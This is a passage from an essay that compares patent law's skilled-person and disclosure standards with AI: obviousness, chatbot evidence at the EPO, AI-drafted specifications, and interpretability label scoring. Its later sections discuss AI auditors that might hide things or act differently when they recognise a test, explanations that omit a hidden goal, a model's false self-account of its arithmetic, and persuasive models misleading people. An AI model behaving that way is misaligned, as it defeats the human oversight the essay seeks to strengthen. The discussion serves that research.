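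Some drug companies object that a person using AI has extraordinary rather than ordinary skill. Others argue that AI drug discovery is still experimental, or that only a few inventors can afford the best tools. Ni replies that courts have treated slow and expensive techniques as routine. In a 2009 case about cloning genes, the Federal Circuit held that well-known techniques had made once unpredictable results predictable. These precedents show that using a tool can be part of ordinary skill even if the tool is powerful and expensive. Whether people in a particular field ordinarily use it is still a question of fact, and the answer may differ between drug discovery and furniture design.

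Many commentators fear that AI will make almost everything obvious. Ni thinks it could also have the opposite effect, because drug companies keep their best models and data secret. The skilled person knows only what is public, so would have weaker tools than the real inventors. A molecule that a company's own model found easily might look surprising to the skilled person, and the company would get a patent it did not deserve.

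Ni would eventually replace the obviousness test for these drugs with a standard called "inventive commercial viability". The US drug regulator would assess the technical questions, and the patent office would make the decision. No one would have to guess what an average AI model could do, but a product's commercial prospects would have a role that the Supreme Court denied them in the doorknob case.

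### A person with tools or a machine

Other scholars would replace the skilled person with a machine. In an October 2025 editorial, Roberto Dini argued that only an equally capable AI could fairly judge an invention made entirely by AI, because people would find all such inventions non-obvious. The judging AI would find the same solution if given the same problem and prior art, so every AI invention would be obvious.

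Jani and Aithani report this argument in *Obvious to Whom?* and reply that it treats all AI models as alike. AlphaProteo can design proteins, for example, but AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can't. Even models with the same design can produce different answers, particularly if their training data differ. They also point out that an inventor is never the standard for judging their own invention, so it would be absurd to use the protein-folding model AlphaFold to decide whether its own inventions were obvious.

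Jani and Aithani go too far when they call it "computationally impossible" for another model to reach the same conclusion without the same training data. People with different educations often solve a problem in the same way, and so can different models. An experiment could test whether they do in a particular case. Jani and Aithani themselves support a test of this kind, proposed by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, of whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. They suggest using a general-purpose language model trained on generic prior art.

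Just Patent Law (2026) quotes a European Patent Office (EPO) decision, T 0528/25, which held that inventions developed using AI may be non-obvious to the skilled person. The board also thought such inventions require some human input or influence, so a person could in principle be named as the inventor.

Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, accepts that a "CHOSITA", a computer having ordinary skill in the art, might replace the skilled person, but argues that inventions that come from flashes of insight would remain non-obvious because AI cannot have such flashes. Perritt's example is Nikola Tesla's sudden idea for an electric motor, which he contrasts with Thomas Edison's methodical experiments, a method he thinks AI can imitate.

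This distinction would be hard to apply. Under the US statute, the way an inventor made an invention does not count against it, and Ni notes that the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that inventions must reveal a "flash of creative genius". If a flash matters only as evidence that nobody could have predicted the result, as Perritt could reply, then courts could examine predictability directly. The premise about AI is also weak. Ni describes models that design new molecular structures independently, and courts have no way to tell whether such a design came from insight or from methodical search.

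Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, treats patents as a bargain between inventors and society, and argues that replacing the skilled person with a machine would be neither proportionate nor appropriate. The skilled person could still use AI where that is part of routine work. Someone who lacks the tools used to create an invention may be unable to recreate it, so Kahwaji would require inventors to disclose more about the AI they used and perhaps to give others access to it.

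A human with AI tools seems a better standard than a machine alone, because it describes how most research now happens and does not require a court to choose one machine for a whole field. Courts would still have to decide which tools the person has and how well the person uses them.

### Asking a language model what the skilled person would think

Perhaps a court could ask a language model. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1193/23* (2025) concerned a machine that spins yarn in fast rotors held by magnetic bearings. The patent covered a method of checking the control system that keeps each rotor in position, or the data connection to its motor, and stopping the rotor if there was a fault. An earlier patent described monitoring the air gap in the bearing and switching off the drive if the gap went outside set limits.

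The patent's owner, Rieter, argued that "checking" meant a single test and "monitoring" meant something different, so the earlier patent had not described the invention. At the hearing, Rieter read out answers from ChatGPT that supported this interpretation. The board could not consider their exact content because Rieter had not submitted them in writing, but it added that ChatGPT's answers were in themselves irrelevant because the issue was how the skilled person would understand the words.

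The board found that the growing use of chatbots does not justify assuming that a chatbot's answer reflects how a skilled person in the relevant field would have understood the terms at the relevant time. Users do not know what data the chatbot learned from, and its answer can depend heavily on the context and on how they word the question. Technical literature could have shown what the terms meant, but Rieter had submitted none. The board adopted a broader interpretation and held that the method was not new.

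GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* summarises two other decisions that took a similar approach. In T 0206/22, one objection was that a chatbot may use documents published after the relevant date. In T 0535/21, a board accepted that Microsoft Copilot's answer about the safety of microcontrollers might well be correct, but wanted independent sources to confirm it.

Hughes (2025), in *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art*, considers the objection about unknown training data the weakest, because large models have probably learned the common knowledge of most technical fields. The date of the training data is a more serious problem. Claude gave a sensible technical definition when Hughes asked it to interpret the word "gathered" in a disputed patent on a tobacco product, but Hughes acknowledges that the model might have learned from published commentary on the dispute.

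An archived model would solve the problem of dates. Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues suggest in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* that for a patent application filed after Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, the parties could ask Llama 2 to solve the technical problem and see whether it proposes the invention. As of autumn 2025, however, the prevailing view was that the EPO's skilled person does not routinely use such models.

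Language models can give different answers to the same question, so someone would also have to decide how many times to ask. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proposing the invention each time, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A party who showed the court only the successful answer would make the invention look far more obvious than it was. For the test to be fair, whoever runs it would have to fix the wording and the number of attempts in advance, report every answer, and consider whether a skilled person could have picked out the right one.

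Gierse and colleagues also point out that European examiners define the technical problem only after they know the invention. The model would therefore receive a question that perhaps nobody had asked at the time, and choosing the right question can be a large part of inventing something.

### AI-drafted patents

AI can also write patent specifications. IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?* (2025) reports a growing consensus that AI may help life-science companies meet the disclosure requirements after *Amgen*. Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, argue that AI will also lead patent offices to mistakenly grant patents more often on inventions that nobody has adequately described, and to mistakenly refuse good applications more often because an earlier AI-written document appears to describe the same invention.

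Stanford University's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) tested this by asking two AI systems made for drafting patents, and the general-purpose model ChatGPT-4o, to write specifications for four technologies involving the flow of fluids. Two already existed and two were hypothetical.

The specifications for existing technologies generally contained enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the invention, but had some errors. None of the tools produced a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies, though their specifications still looked credible. Ouellette and colleagues thought many of the specifications would satisfy patent examiners, who work under time pressure and often pay more attention to novelty and obviousness than to disclosure.

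The test was small and covered a single field, and newer models may solve problems that those tools could not. But a better model might also write more convincing descriptions of things that do not work. Such descriptions are likely to be hard to discredit in the US, where the law presumes that prior art is enabling. An inventor who solved such a problem might have to prove that an earlier, machine-written description was useless.

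Ouellette and colleagues propose that inventors should have to make at least one version of an invention before applying for a patent, or meet a stricter disclosure standard. US law doesn't currently require them to have built anything. Other proposals include bringing in outside experts, using AI to find suspicious disclosures, and extending the current nine-month limit for challenging a patent's disclosure. Requiring inventors to make something is probably the most useful proposal, because fluent writing can't substitute for a working device.

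### How one model scores another model's labels

Interpretability researchers use AI as a reader largely because they have too much to read. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in the tool used on Claude 3.5 Haiku would need about 250 working years. AI models therefore write many of the feature labels, and other models often score them.

In a common scoring method, researchers show a language model passages in which a feature is active, together with the feature's activation on each word. This model, the explainer, writes a label such as "names of medicines". A second model, the simulator, receives the label and new passages without the activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. A program then compares the predictions with the real values.

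Suppose the new passages contain these five words. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Real activation | Simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 8 | 9 |
| ibuprofen | 10 | 9 |
| vitamin | 0 | 6 |
| bread | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 |

The usual measure of the match is the correlation between the two columns:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

Here *a* is the real activation, *p* is the prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages. A perfect match gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations give about 0. In this example *r* is 64/√(88 × 74), or about 0.79. The main error is on "vitamin", which suggests that a narrower label, such as "names of painkillers", might score higher.

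In a simpler method, the second model predicts only which passages activate the feature. Researchers often use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, which can make a label look more precise than it is. Suppose a label lets the model identify 90 per cent of active passages, while wrongly picking out 5 per cent of inactive ones. The model's accuracy on a balanced test is 92.5 per cent. But if the feature is active in only one passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 ordinary passages the model will pick out 90 active passages and 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its choices will be right.

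Both scores measure something close to explanation utility with a language model as the reader, so they depend on which model is used. The same label may score higher with a stronger simulator because that simulator can guess what a vague label means, much as a "genius" can follow a poor patent. A score of 0.79 should be reported with the simulator's name and version.

A high score from a model does not show that people could use the label. The explainer and the simulator may share an association that people lack, especially if both come from the same developer. Experimenters can check this directly by giving people the same labels and passages and seeing whether the labels that work best for the simulator also work best for them. They would need to include low-scoring labels too, because a model that gives every label a high score doesn't help them decide which ones to trust.

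A high score does not show what a feature does, either, because it measures only how well a label predicts when the feature is active. A label could predict this perfectly even if switching the feature off had no effect on the model's answers. Recent experiments give reasons to distinguish predicting a feature's activity from knowing what it does. The country-name feature that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 had an accurate label but no counterpart in a second autoencoder. In the 2026 experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, descriptions of a model's activations did not help AI agents predict the effect of changing a prompt.

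Neither experiment measured how closely automated scores generally match human judgement or causal tests. But the results suggest using the scores mainly to decide which labels to examine further. When a label supports an important interpretability claim, researchers should also test the label with human readers and intervene on the feature.

### Explanations that only an AI can follow

An explanation might be too complicated for any person to understand but still useful to an AI. Suppose an AI auditor uses such an explanation to correctly predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar prompts and to fix the model's errors without causing new ones. If understanding is an ability, as some philosophers hold, the auditor understands the model. A patent specification is adequate when its intended reader can use it, even if most people can't. It may therefore seem arbitrary to reject this explanation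 because its reader is a machine.

The usual reply is that people would then rely on the auditor instead of overseeing the model. If the auditor made a mistake, or had a reason to hide something, nobody could tell by reading the explanation. An AI auditor might also share the faults of the model it was checking, particularly if the same company had trained both in similar ways.

People can test the auditor without understanding what it reads, by choosing prompts at random and counting its wrong predictions. But even if it makes no errors on 1,000 prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a model that answers ten million requests a day, that would be 30,000 wrong predictions daily. The test also provides little protection against an auditor that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

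A hypothetical explanation might be a million lines long and come with a one-page summary. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read the full explanation, well over a year of full-time work. A hundred people could share the reading and finish within a week, but none would know how the parts fitted together, so in practice a regulator would read the summary.

The summary is then the interpretability claim, and the million lines support it as a specification supports a patent claim. People could choose 300 lines at random and test each by experiment. If 1 per cent of the lines were false, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false line. But if every line were true and only ten described a hidden goal that the summary left out, the chance that the sample included any of those ten would be about 0.3 per cent.

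A better check would be to ask a second AI, preferably from another developer, to find lines that contradict the summary. People could then examine the few lines it found without having to trust it. As with the single working example in *Agilent*, one confirmed contradiction would be enough to show that the summary is wrong. If the second AI finds nothing, people have to rely on its skill and honesty again.

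The long explanation may be adequate as it stands for someone who wants to repair the model, since the repairs are easy to test. But it is not adequate for a regulator who needs to know that the model has no hidden goals, because the regulator cannot independently check the most important statement in the summary.

A machine-checked proof that no person has read is a different case. Suppose an AI proves that a small language model will never produce a certain command for any input of up to 20 words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ inputs of exactly 20 words, far too many to test. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, an ordinary program that follows fixed logical rules, confirms every step.

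People can rely on a machine-checked proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. They do need to trust the checker, which can be small enough for experts to inspect. They also need to read the statement that was proved and confirm that the mathematical description of the model matches the model in use. So a proof that no person has read doesn't necessarily threaten human oversight, provided people can check its result by a method they understand.

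People may learn very little from the proof, though. It would not explain why the model never produces the command, or show whether it might after further training. The proof would be adequate for an auditor who needed exactly that guarantee, but of little use to an engineer who wanted to change the model. Most interpretability claims are also much harder to state formally. A checker can't verify that a model "has no intention to deceive" until somebody defines deception in terms of the model's calculations, and people would have to judge whether the definition was right.

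### Models that explain themselves

A model might seem the ideal reader of its own workings. Barez and colleagues treat introspective interpretability, in which models interpret themselves, as a separate research approach. They discuss a "privileged access hypothesis", the idea that a model may be able to explain its own computations better than another model can, for instance by drawing on activations that are not visible in its answers.

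Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why a model's explanations of its own workings need testing. The model had presumably learned from human writing how people describe addition, and it could repeat that description without any access to its own method. To test for real access, researchers could strengthen a feature inside the model, such as one for the sea, ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and compare its answers with those from trials in which they changed nothing. They would also have to prevent the model from inferring the answer from its own earlier text, which might already mention the sea.

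Another comparison would use a second model of similar ability:

Advantage of self-explanation = P(correct prediction | model's own account) − P(correct prediction | another model's account)

Readers would use each model's account of the first model to predict how the first model behaves on new prompts. The second model would see only the first model's earlier answers. If the second model's account was just as useful, the first model's account would provide no evidence of privileged access.

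Even real access to its own workings would not make a model a good auditor of itself. Patent law does not let inventors serve as the standard for their own inventions, and a model with something to hide has the same conflict of interest. A model's account of itself is most useful as a source of hypotheses that others can test by intervening on the model.

A model can also adapt its explanation to the person it is talking to by inferring from the conversation what they already know. Some researchers call this agentic interpretability. A pharmacist who asks about the refusal circuit might get an example with two similar drug names, while an engineer might get a list of features and intervention strengths. The approach resembles Ouellette's proposal that patent owners answer researchers' questions, except that the model could answer everyone at any time.

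Such conversations could make an explanation adequate for readers whom a fixed document would fail. They are harder to judge, because each reader's questions change the explanation that reader gets. A fair test would randomly assign readers to a conversation, a written explanation or a conversation about something else. All of them would then predict the model's behaviour on the same new cases without its help. The researchers should keep the transcripts, since an average improvement could hide conversations that misled people.

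If a model teaches well because it can tell which example will satisfy the pharmacist, the same ability could make it persuasive when it is wrong. Someone other than the model should therefore choose the test cases that separate a true account from a false one.
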